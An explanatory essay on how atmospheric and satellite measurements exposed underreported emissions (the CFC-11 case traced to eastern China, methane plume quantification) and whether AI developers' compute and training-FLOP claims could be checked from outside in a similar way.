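# Checking self-reports from outside: how air and satellite measurements exposed underreported emissions, and whether the same can be done for AI compute

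## How self-reports are made and how they are checked from outside

An emissions inventory is an estimate of how much of a gas a company or country released over a period, usually a calendar year. The emitter normally compiles it. Countries that joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 climate treaty, agreed to publish and update inventories of their greenhouse gases. Oil and gas companies compile inventories site by site, and US regulations, EU import standards and voluntary industry schemes rely on these site totals.

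Scientists can also estimate emissions independently, by measuring the gas in the air and working back to its source. These estimates sometimes differ greatly from reported figures. Air measurements showed in 2018 that someone was still releasing the banned gas CFC-11, and *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021) recounts that national inventories have widely underestimated methane from oil and gas. Outside checks on methane have since become routine. A UN system has sent governments free satellite alerts about large leaks since 2023, though only about 12% of the alerts drew any response in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's guide *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*.

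Companies that build artificial intelligence now also report how much computing hardware they have and how much computation went into a model. Outsiders have far less practice checking these self-reports than those about emissions.

### Counting devices and multiplying

Most inventories rest on one multiplication, which the IPCC (2008), the UN's climate science panel, sets out in its primer for inventory compilers:

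Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of something happens, such as tonnes of coal burned, head of cattle or number of gas wells. The emission factor is the assumed average release per unit of that activity. Compilers multiply the two for each narrow category (cars within transport, for example), then add up the categories to get a national total for each gas. The result is called a bottom-up inventory.

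An emission factor is an average that researchers measure on a sample of devices and a regulator then applies to every device of that type. Under *Table W-1 to Subpart W of Part 98* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in its January 2025 version, an operator that counts equipment records 4.77 standard cubic feet of gas an hour for each separator at an oil well, whether or not it leaks. An operator that surveys for leaks instead uses *Table W-2 to Subpart W of Part 98*, and records 5.5, 9.6 or 16 cubic feet an hour for each leaking valve it finds, depending on the survey method. The choice of survey method alone can therefore nearly triple the emissions recorded for a leaking valve.

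Suppose a company owns 1,000 valves and the factor is half a gram of methane an hour for each. Over a year it reports:

1,000 valves × 0.5 g per hour × 8,760 hours = 4.38 tonnes

Now suppose one valve sticks open. On a gas site, this could be the dump valve on a separator, the vessel that splits what comes up the well into gas and liquid. The valve should open briefly to drain liquid into a storage tank. When it jams open, gas follows the liquid and escapes from the tank. Suppose it escapes at 26 kilograms an hour. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) used that rate as the cut-off for the highest-emitting 1% of production sites in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas. In one week the valve lets out 4.37 tonnes, about what the company reports for all thousand valves in a year. The reported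 figure doesn't change, because the company still has 1,000 valves and the factor is still half a gram an hour. The tank has its own factor, but that factor assumes the tank is working normally.

The factor accounts for stuck valves only if the sample behind it contained them in their true proportion. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one valve in 10,000 is stuck at any moment. The true average is then about 3.1 grams an hour, of which 0.5 comes from ordinary leakage and 2.6 (26,000 ÷ 10,000) from stuck valves. A team that measures 200 valves has a 98% chance of finding none stuck, in which case it will publish a factor of 0.5, six times too low. In the remaining 2% of cases it finds one and gets about 130 grams an hour, forty times too high, and somebody will probably want to discard the stuck valve's reading as an outlier.

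Something like this seems to have happened in the Barnett. Zavala-Araiza and colleagues simulated about 17,400 production sites 10,000 times, drawing leak rates from published measurements and assuming every component was working normally. The simulated total was 20,000 kilograms of methane an hour, while an independent estimate from measurements of whole sites was 31,000. The two agreed reasonably well for the lowest-emitting 90% of sites, but not for the highest emitters. The simulation produced an average of 13 sites above 26 kilograms an hour, compared with 170 in the estimate from site measurements. The team attributed the difference to abnormal conditions such as stuck dump valves. They inferred this from the gap, because nobody visited the 170 sites to find the faults. An infrared survey of over 8,000 sites by helicopter or plane is consistent with their explanation, since tank vents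 and hatches made up roughly 90% of the large sources it detected.

### Starting from the air

A top-down estimate starts instead with measurements of the air from towers, aircraft or satellites. The instruments measure the gas's mole fraction, which is its share of all the molecules in the air, in parts per billion or per trillion. An analyst then uses a model of the winds to work out which emissions, and where, would have produced those readings. This step is called inverse modelling.

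Measurements of methane in the air have the advantage of including every source, even a forgotten well or a stuck valve, whether or not anyone has a category for it. They also include methane from nearby marshes and cattle, which is hard to separate out. The National Academies' *Improving Characterization of Anthropogenic Methane Emissions in the United States* (2018), a review that four US federal agencies requested, lists this difficulty among the method's main weaknesses, along with sparse coverage and errors in the wind models.

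*A Bayesian hierarchical model for methane emission source apportionment* (2025) describes a controlled test of source attribution, in which researchers released known amounts of methane at a test site and a model inferred the sources from sensors around it. The model's total for the site was only 4.5% too high because its errors for individual sources largely cancelled. It overestimated emissions from the tanks by 81.8% and underestimated those from one of the separators by 37.7%.

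An inventory compiled in good faith and a competent air measurement can disagree for several reasons, of which timing is probably the most common. An inventory covers a year, while an aircraft campaign typically lasts a few days and flies around midday, when the air is well mixed. The National Academies note that emissions from oil and gas systems can vary by more than 50% from one day to the next, so a few days of flights may give a figure that is too high or too low for the year. In the survey behind *Assessing Methane Emissions from Shale Gas Production in China*, a handful of sources accounted for 79.6% of the methane, and these sources tended to be intermittent, so a short visit would often miss them and measure too little. Emission factors can be too low for much the same reason.

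Measurements from outside can check a self-report only if it is specific about place and time. The National Academies concluded that outside measurements could not verify the US methane inventory in its existing form because it consisted of annual totals for the whole country. They recommended a version on a map grid, with time steps that match the observations.

### Bad method, missing sources, concealment

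A report may be wrong because its method is flawed, its list of sources is inaccurate, or the person filing it was dishonest.

A bad method means that the emitter included the right sources but miscounted them or multiplied by the wrong emission factor. In 2018, some US factors for oil and gas still dated from a 1996 study. Between the 2011 and 2015 editions of the US inventory, the estimated number of pneumatic controllers per well (gas-driven devices that operate valves, and a large source of methane) rose by 90% because of better data. According to the literature review in *Modeling Methane Intensity of Oil and Gas Upstream Activities by Production Profile* (2024), a 2022 study estimated that the United Kingdom's official figure for methane from oil and gas extraction and transport was a fifth of the figure from a method using direct measurements. The study attributed the gap to outdated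 or incorrect factors, incomplete activity data and poor information on venting. Real cases often combine several causes like this.

Missing sources are emitters left out of the sum. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 inventory omitted gathering facilities, which collect gas from many wells, and this omission explained about half the gap between that inventory and the site measurements in the Barnett. The agency added them the following year. Sometimes the reporting rules cause the omission. *Recent Advances Toward Transparent Methane Emissions Monitoring*, a review article, describes heavy-oil sites that legally report zero methane despite measurable releases, because operators need to report only above a threshold. Routine inventories also largely leave out faults such as the stuck valve.

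Concealment means that someone knows about the emissions and leaves them out on purpose, but that person may not be the one who signs the report. For example, a factory making a banned gas hides it from its government, which may then send the UN a false total in good faith.

Measurements from the air can show the same excess over the reported figure whether the cause is a bad method, missing sources or concealment. Identifying the cause takes other evidence, and the remedies are very different. A bad method calls for better emission factors, missing sources for a more complete list, and concealment for inspectors.

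### What a compute claim contains

Claims about AI computing come in a few forms, and people mix them up constantly.

The simplest self-report of AI compute is a number of chips. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Elon Musk has posted several times on X about the Colossus data centers of his company xAI. Crusoe, a data center developer, published both the power capacity and the number of chips for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centers, collects such statements and warns that industry sources who mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 individual processors. An NVL72 is a server with 72 processors, so read literally, the phrase would mean 3.6 million processors. To compare sites with different hardware, Epoch AI converts everything to H100-equivalents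 by adding up the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and dividing by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A claim may instead give a site's power capacity in megawatts, which can refer to IT power or to the power of the whole site. IT power is the electricity that the computers use. Epoch AI estimates its peak by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. The whole site draws more because of cooling and electrical losses, and the ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). At peak load, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A "100-megawatt data center" could therefore have 100 megawatts of IT power, or about 83 or 71 if the figure covers the whole site.

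Training compute, the last form, belongs to a model and not to a building. It is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula from the hardware side:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilization, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose developer disclosed 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 × 10¹² operations a second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This speed is half the one in Epoch AI's unit because it is for 16-bit arithmetic, so a claim should also specify the type of arithmetic. Estimating such a total from a site's power is a separate problem.

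The formula is structured like an emissions inventory. Chip-hours correspond to the activity data, and speed times utilization corresponds to the emission factor, with the 50% utilization figure in place of the assumed leak rate. The result can be wrong for the same reasons: the utilization figure may be a guess, the count may omit some computation, or the developer may lie. The Commission, for example, wants developers to count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, but lets them leave out failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

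Training compute can also be calculated from the model's design. For many large language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that the two methods' results can differ by a factor of two without anyone cheating.

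### Why a claim might be too high or too low

Emitters mostly gain from reporting low emissions, but with compute the incentive depends on the audience. Investors, customers and prospective employees are likely to be impressed by a big cluster. A company courting them has reason to count chips it has ordered as if they were running, or to quote the final size of a half-built site, and it can do either without making a false statement.

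Developers must also report to regulators. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the Commission's formula, 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach that threshold in about 23 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission's guidelines gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce these duties with fines. They also accept any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore, in good faith, estimate 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that really took 1.2 × 10²⁵, which would put it just under the threshold.

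Erben and colleagues worry that a developer acting in bad faith may understate a declared model's training compute or not declare the model at all. For declared models, they suggest that the regulator compare the hardware-based figure with the design-based one and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that the developer supplies both figures, so a careful cheat would make them agree. For undeclared computing clusters, they mention satellite images, remote sensing and energy tracking, though perhaps only as a last resort against high-risk actors already under suspicion.

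Can outsiders use images, heat and electricity data to test a company's claims about its computing capacity and training runs, as air measurements have tested emissions reports? If this works only for some claims, which ones, and how far from the truth must a claim be before anyone could tell?

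## Catching banned CFC-11 from the air and tracing it to eastern China

CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is an industrial gas that factories used for decades to make insulating foam. It forms the bubbles in the foam, stays inside them for years and slowly leaks out. When it reaches the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The gas has no natural source, so analysts don't have to subtract emissions from sources such as marshes and cattle, as they do with methane.

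The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to phase out CFC production by 2010. It exempted production for uses that don't release the gas, such as making other chemicals, but countries had to report all production, including exempt production, to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), puts reported production at under 500 tonnes a year since 2010, compared with a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s.

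Finding CFC-11 in the air didn't contradict these reports, because the treaty limits production, not emissions, and old foam was still leaking. The CFC-11 in existing foam and cooling equipment, called the "bank", amounted to roughly a million tonnes or more, and tens of thousands of tonnes escaped from it legally each year. If the reports were right, though, the bank and its emissions were shrinking, so the concentration in the air should have fallen a little faster every year, up to a limit of about 2% a year.

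### The decline slows

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that emissions had instead risen. They used measurements from NOAA, which monitors the air at 12 remote sites between the Canadian Arctic and the South Pole. About once a week, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks when the wind blows from a clean direction and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that sample the air several times a day. Because the sites are remote, the readings reflect the air of a whole hemisphere rather than emissions from a nearby factory.

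Between 2002 and 2012 the mole fraction of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year, although forecasters had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The decline then slowed, to only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. NOAA had expected 2.5 ppt a year for 2015 to 2017.

A drifting instrument could produce a false trend, but NOAA measured CFC-11 with three systems, and all three showed the slowdown. By repeatedly re-analysing the same cylinders of stored air, the team estimated that its measurement scales had stayed consistent to within 0.1 to 0.2 ppt from 2010 to 2017. A slowdown of about 1 ppt a year adds up to far more than 0.2 ppt within a few years. Rigby, one of the co-authors, later reported in a blog post, *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, that data from a second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE),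 supported the finding.

### From concentration to tonnes

To turn a concentration into emissions, the team used a mass balance. The amount of CFC-11 in the air grows by what people emit and shrinks by what the stratosphere destroys, so:

E = dB/dt + B/τ

E is emissions per year, B is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, dB/dt is the yearly change in that amount, and τ is the gas's lifetime. Montzka and colleagues mainly used a lifetime of 57.5 years, so the atmosphere destroys 1/57.5 of its CFC-11 each year.

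A simplified version of their calculation treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box. The fall of 2.1 ppt a year in 2002–2012 was equal to 0.85% a year, so the average mole fraction was about 247 ppt. In 2015–2017 it was about 230 ppt. One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes. Then:

2002–2012: E = −2.1 + 247/57.5 = 2.2 ppt a year, or about 53,000 tonnes

2015–2017: E = −1.0 + 230/57.5 = 3.0 ppt a year, or about 73,000 tonnes

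In the earlier period the atmosphere destroyed 4.3 ppt of CFC-11 a year, but the concentration fell by only 2.1 ppt, so emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. In the later period emissions replaced 3.0 of the 4.0 ppt destroyed each year.

Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%. The one-box version gives a larger rise, partly because the periods differ and partly because the team's model had three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. The stratosphere takes a couple of years to catch up with the air below, so just after the slowdown it was still losing CFC-11 at roughly the old rate. The one-box version misses this lag and overstates emissions.

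The accepted range for CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is 43 to 67 years. In the one-box calculation, the 2002–2012 figure would be 89,000 tonnes with a 43-year lifetime and 39,000 with a 67-year lifetime. The later figure shifts almost as much, so the rise between the two periods stays between about 17,000 and 21,000 tonnes. The method is therefore much better at detecting a change in emissions than at measuring their level, which helped here because the change was what looked suspicious.

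### Ruling out the weather

The equation treats τ as constant, but the CFC-11 concentration at surface stations depends on air circulation as well as chemistry. Stratospheric air has lost part of its CFC-11, so it dilutes the air below when it sinks. If this exchange weakens for a few years, the surface concentration falls more slowly even if emissions don't change.

The removal of CFC-11 from the atmosphere would have to slow a lot to explain the whole slowdown in its decline. If emissions had stayed at 2.2 ppt a year, a fall of only 1.0 ppt a year would mean that the atmosphere was removing 3.2 ppt a year instead of 4.0. That is a fifth less, equivalent to CFC-11's lifetime rising from 57.5 years to 72. Smaller changes were quite possible, though, and a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts winds worldwide) occurred in late 2015 and early 2016.

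To test this, the team ran three-dimensional models of the atmosphere with winds reconstructed from weather records. The simulated CFC-11 fell more slowly after 2012 than the real CFC-11 when they used the rising emissions from the three-box calculation, and faster when they held emissions at the 2012 level. They concluded that circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise of 13,000 tonnes.

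There was other evidence that emissions had risen. About 95% of CFC-11 emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and air takes roughly a year to mix across the equator, so northern air always contains slightly more of the gas. After 2012 this difference between the hemispheres grew by 50%, to a size last seen in the late 1990s. Slower mixing could explain the growth only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 years to 1.7. The team checked this with two other industrial gases that come mostly from the north, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, and found that the mixing time had changed by less than 10%. The difference also did not widen in any of the simulations with constant emissions.

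Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. In autumn, polluted air from that region sometimes reaches the observatory, bringing higher levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, a solvent. These two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team also used a wind model to trace the sampled air backwards, and found that the air high in these gases had passed over eastern Asia.

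Montzka and colleagues also made a rough estimate for China. They multiplied the country's known HCFC-22 emissions by the ratio of the CFC-11 rise to the HCFC-22 rise at Mauna Loa, which gave 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year for 2014–2017. They warned that the data couldn't firmly identify the source, and in slides from the week after publication they still described the country as not yet identified. Their caution was sensible, because the later estimate for eastern China, from much closer stations, was less than half as large.

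### Old foam or new production

Emissions could also rise without new production if the bank leaked faster. The team calculated that, if the countries' reports were accurate, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to roughly double, from about 3.5% to 7%. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but these emissions should increase slowly and mainly in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s. US emissions had declined between 2008 and 2014. Stockpiles outside foam were too small to matter. Some chemical plants make CFC-11 by accident as a by-product, but the team expected the amounts to be fairly small and the plants to capture most of it.

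Researchers concluded that the most likely explanation was new, unreported production. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, and the inference depended on estimates of the bank (the CFC-11 still held in existing foam and equipment), which nobody had measured directly. Still, the alternatives all required something implausible to have started around 2013.

The violation was larger than the emissions alone indicate, because only part of the CFC-11 escapes right away when a factory makes the gas and blows it into foam. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) used industry estimates that 4–10% leaks during production and 17–50% while the foam is blown. At the low end of both ranges, about a fifth escapes, so each tonne in the air represents about five tonnes made, while at the high end it represents fewer than two. They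 estimated that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Most of that range is well above the estimate of excess emissions.

### Tracing the plumes to two provinces

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed down the source using two much nearer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Stations this close record brief spikes in CFC-11 when plumes from the mainland pass over. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the spikes grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their own regions.

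A larger spike may come from a larger source or from wind that blew more directly from the source to the station. Inverse modelling separates the two. For each reading, a wind model estimates how much a given amount of emissions from each region would have added at the station. The analyst then works out which emissions would best reproduce all the readings together.

A made-up example with one station, two regions and two days shows how this works. On Monday the wind comes mostly over region A. The model gives an extra 2 ppt at the station for every thousand tonnes that A emits per year, and 0.5 ppt for every thousand tonnes from B. On Thursday the wind has shifted and the two numbers swap. The station reads 22 ppt above the clean-air level on Monday and 13 ppt above it on Thursday. If A and B now stand for each region's emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

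2A + 0.5B = 22

0.5A + 2B = 13

The only solution is A = 10 and B = 4. A real inversion uses many readings and divides the map into many small areas. The readings and the modelled winds both contain errors, so no set of emissions fits exactly. The analyst looks for the best fit, usually starting from a prior guess about where emissions are likely.

The example also shows where the method fails. If A and B lie in the same direction from the station, the wind always carries emissions from both, and the two equations come out nearly identical. The analyst then learns the sum of A and B fairly well but can't tell how much came from each, much as the methane model in the controlled test got the site's total nearly right and the tanks badly wrong. If air from a third region, C, never reaches the station, C doesn't appear in the equations, and the fit would be equally good whether its emissions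 were zero or enormous.

Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers' article for general readers, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* (Dialogue Earth), attributes eastern China's increase primarily to the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the areas around them.

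The remaining share could not be traced because the stations covered only part of the world. Gosan and Hateruma mostly receive air from eastern China, the Korean peninsula and western Japan, so the estimate leaves out western China. Other stations in the network covered parts of Europe, North America and Australia. Much of the rest of the world, including most of Africa and South America, was like region C, with no station close enough to detect plumes.

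### What investigators found at the factories

Others had already visited the factories by the time Rigby and colleagues published. In June 2018, about a month after the first paper, a campaign group called the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) identified eight companies in four Chinese provinces that were using CFC-11 to make foam. The New York Times corroborated this with its own reporting, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*.

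The full report, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), came out on 9 July. EIA had spoken to 21 foam makers, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11. According to Down To Earth's *It's banned and depletes ozone layer, still China uses it*, the companies estimated that 70% to 100% of their production used it. Many knew that it was illegal, but used it because it was cheaper and made better foam. That November, EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* announced that independent laboratory tests had confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples the companies had supplied.

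The companies had little reason to confess falsely to a crime, and their admissions, together with the laboratory tests, leave little doubt that they used the gas. EIA's estimate that up to 70% of China's rigid foam contained CFC-11 is less certain, because it was based on conversations with a small number of companies that EIA had picked itself. EIA's visits could show who was using CFC-11 and why, but not how much of it the country released. Air measurements could estimate emissions, but the tracing study couldn't determine which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's press release, *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

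### How China and the industry responded

China's government carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019, announced stricter enforcement, and reported to the treaty's meetings in both years. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, the government confirmed that inspectors had found banned substances in factories, though in amounts far smaller than the air measurements implied. The government also reported arrests, seizures of material and the demolition of production facilities. The country's plastics industry association called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents, which EIA welcomed.

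The European fluorocarbon producers' association, EFCTC, said it shared the concern and wanted the sources found, but argued that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and wouldn't significantly affect ozone recovery even if they continued at that level. Montzka and colleagues had described the same emissions as slowing the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both figures can be true, because EFCTC compared the extra chlorine with the total, while Montzka's team compared it with the yearly decline. Which comparison matters more depends on how long the emissions last. In 2021, Montzka and colleagues cited a projection that the air would contain 300 ppt of extra chlorine in 2100 if production continued and emissions stayed at their 2002–2016 average. They expected less than 60 ppt if production had really stopped. EFCTC's reassurance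 therefore looks too strong if nobody had acted.

### Emissions fall again

Two papers published in Nature in February 2021 showed that the emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues used data from both global networks and found that by the end of 2019 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1.0% a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had shrunk to its earlier size. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 no longer rose with the other pollutants in the autumn of 2019, even though emissions from eastern Asia would have affected the air there as much as before.

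This time they corrected their estimates for circulation. They fed a smooth history of emissions into two three-dimensional models with realistic winds, applied the three-box calculation to the simulated readings, and compared the result with the emissions they had put in. They then subtracted the error from the estimate based on real measurements. In 2018 they had feared that circulation might account for half of the rise, but the corrected rise between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018 was still 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year. The correction did turn the puzzlingly flat emissions of 2002–2012 into a decline of about 2% a year, which is closer to what a shrinking bank should produce.

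For the other paper, Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, repeated the regional analysis with newer data from Gosan and Hateruma. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) puts the two sets of results side by side:

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
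| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure: up to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Most of the ± 10 in the global column comes from uncertainty in how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. An error in that lifetime would shift all three rows together, so the changes between rows are more reliable than the individual values. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

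Park and colleagues also tracked carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, a usual by-product of making it. Emissions of both from eastern China changed in much the same way as CFC-11 emissions. This is fairly good evidence that plants in the region were making CFC-11, since a factory that only used imported CFC-11 to blow foam would have no reason to release carbon tetrachloride.

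Publicity from the 2018 paper and enforcement probably explain much of the fall in emissions, but some Chinese plants may have cut back earlier for reasons that nobody has established. Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. However, emissions from eastern China were already lower in 2018 than in 2014–2017, and related chemicals suggest that production dropped during 2017–2018, when the paper was still in review or had only just appeared. Yearly averages can't show whether the 2018 fall came before or after the paper's publication in May. Global emissions stayed high throughout 2018 and dropped in 2019, after the inspections. The pandemic wasn't the cause, because the concentration's rate of decline and the emissions from eastern China had both returned to their pre-2013 values before the end of 2019.

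### What remained unexplained

Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall in emissions by 2019, and the location of the rest is unknown. The global rise was 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year and eastern China's was 7,000 ± 4,000, which leaves 6,000 unaccounted for. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty on that remainder is about 8,000 tonnes a year, so it could be zero. Montzka and colleagues still thought other regions had probably contributed, but the station measurements couldn't confirm this or rule it out.

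The amount of gas that factories produced is even less certain. The team estimated that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank by the start of 2020. For eastern China, Park and colleagues estimated 75,000 tonnes (range 46,000 to 112,000). Eastern China could account for nearly all of the global figure if that figure is near its low end, but most of the gas must be elsewhere if it is near the high end. The gas will leak for decades and will be indistinguishable in air measurements from CFC-11 leaking from old, legal foam.

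It is also unclear whether production has stopped. Whether emissions in 2019 were still too high depends on how much the old bank would have released by then, and the team's estimates of this differ so much that the excess in 2019 could be anywhere from 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes a year. The small amounts that Chinese inspectors found don't explain the tens of thousands of tonnes a year that someone must have made.

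### How long it took, and the gaps in the network

Emissions began to rise around 2013, and the paper reporting the rise appeared in May 2018. Some of this delay comes from the method itself. The team needed measurements up to the middle of 2018 to estimate emissions for 2017, for instance, and several years of data to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary shift in the winds. EIA published its full report less than two months after the paper, while the study that traced the emissions to Shandong and Hebei took another year. Emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019, and the papers confirming this came out in February 2021, about eight years after the rise began.

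A wider network of stations could make tracing faster. The CFC-11 emissions were traced as quickly as they were because two stations happened to be downwind of the right provinces. When the 2021 papers came out, Ray Weiss of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, a lead scientist at AGAGE, said in a University of Bristol release that the treaty's member countries were taking steps to expand measurements in key regions so that they could locate and quantify future unexpected emissions of controlled gases. Those gases also include HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture.

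Rigby and colleagues could show that emissions had risen because the Gosan and Hateruma stations had been recording CFC-11 since before the rise, which gave them 2008–2012 to compare with. A new station in an unmonitored region can start measuring emissions fairly soon, but it will take time to show whether they are rising because it has no earlier readings.

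## Measuring a methane leak from an aircraft or satellite

Station measurements narrowed the source of the new CFC-11 to two provinces but could not identify a factory. Outsiders can often find the individual tank or vent that is leaking methane, because some aircraft and satellites carry instruments that photograph the escaping gas. Analysts then use the image to estimate how fast the site is releasing it.

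### From reflected sunlight to a map of gas

Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. Satellites detect it using light between 1,600 and 2,500 nanometres, according to *Assessing the Potential of the MTG-FCI Geostationary Mission*. Sunlight passes through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the instrument. Extra methane anywhere along that path dims the light at the wavelengths methane absorbs but barely changes neighbouring ones. The instrument records the light separately for each pixel, a patch of ground that may be a few metres or several kilometres wide.

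The ground also affects the light, since a wet field or an asphalt road reflects less than dry sand. Imaging spectrometers help analysts separate this effect from methane's by splitting the light into hundreds of narrow bands. Most analysts then apply a matched filter, which *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) describes. The filter estimates the typical spectrum of the scene and how it varies, then flags pixels that differ from it in the way methane would cause. Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites built to map land, has only two bands useful for detecting methane, centred on 1,610 and 2,190 nanometres. Methane absorbs more strongly in the second, so analysts compare the two, often using an image from another day to cancel out the ground's effect.

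Finally, analysts subtract the methane that would be there anyway, about 10 grams above each square metre. This leaves a map of excess methane, on which a leak appears as a plume stretching downwind.

### From the map to a rate

The map gives the amount of gas in the air at one moment. To get a rate, analysts also need to know how quickly the wind is carrying the gas away. Varon, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale satellite observations of atmospheric methane plumes*, developed algorithms for this step, and most teams now use a method called integrated mass enhancement (IME):

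Q = U × IME / L

Q is the emission rate, IME the total excess methane in the plume, L the plume's length and U the effective wind speed. Suppose a plume contains 500 kg of excess methane, is 1 km long and moves at 2 metres a second. The wind takes 500 seconds to carry gas the length of the plume, so the source must release 500 kg every 500 seconds to keep the plume topped up:

Q = 2 m/s × 500 kg ÷ 1,000 m = 1 kg a second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour

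L is usually the square root of the plume's area, so this plume covers one square kilometre. The excess methane averages half a gram per square metre, only 5% above normal.

The estimate also depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the plume. If a tighter outline has a quarter of the area but still contains 350 of the 500 kg, L falls to 500 metres and the estimate rises to 1.4 kg a second. To limit such errors, analysts calibrate the effective wind speed on simulated plumes with known emission rates. For EnMAP, a German research satellite, *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) gives U = 0.37 × U₁₀ + 0.69, where U₁₀ is the wind speed in metres a second at a height of 10 metres.

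Any percentage error in U becomes the same percentage error in the rate. If the effective wind in the example was really 3 metres a second, the source was releasing 5.4 tonnes an hour and the estimate of 3.6 is a third too low. *HyGAS* (2026), which describes open software for processing methane images, analyses an EnMAP image of a landfill in Buenos Aires. It takes a wind of 2.68 metres a second from a weather model and assumes an error of 1.0. The EnMAP equation above then gives a U of 1.68 ± 0.37, so the wind alone makes the rate uncertain by about 22%. *Daily detection and quantification of methane leaks using Sentinel-3* (2022) combines wind, measurement and method errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the landfill's measurement and method errors were 15% each, the total would be about 31%.

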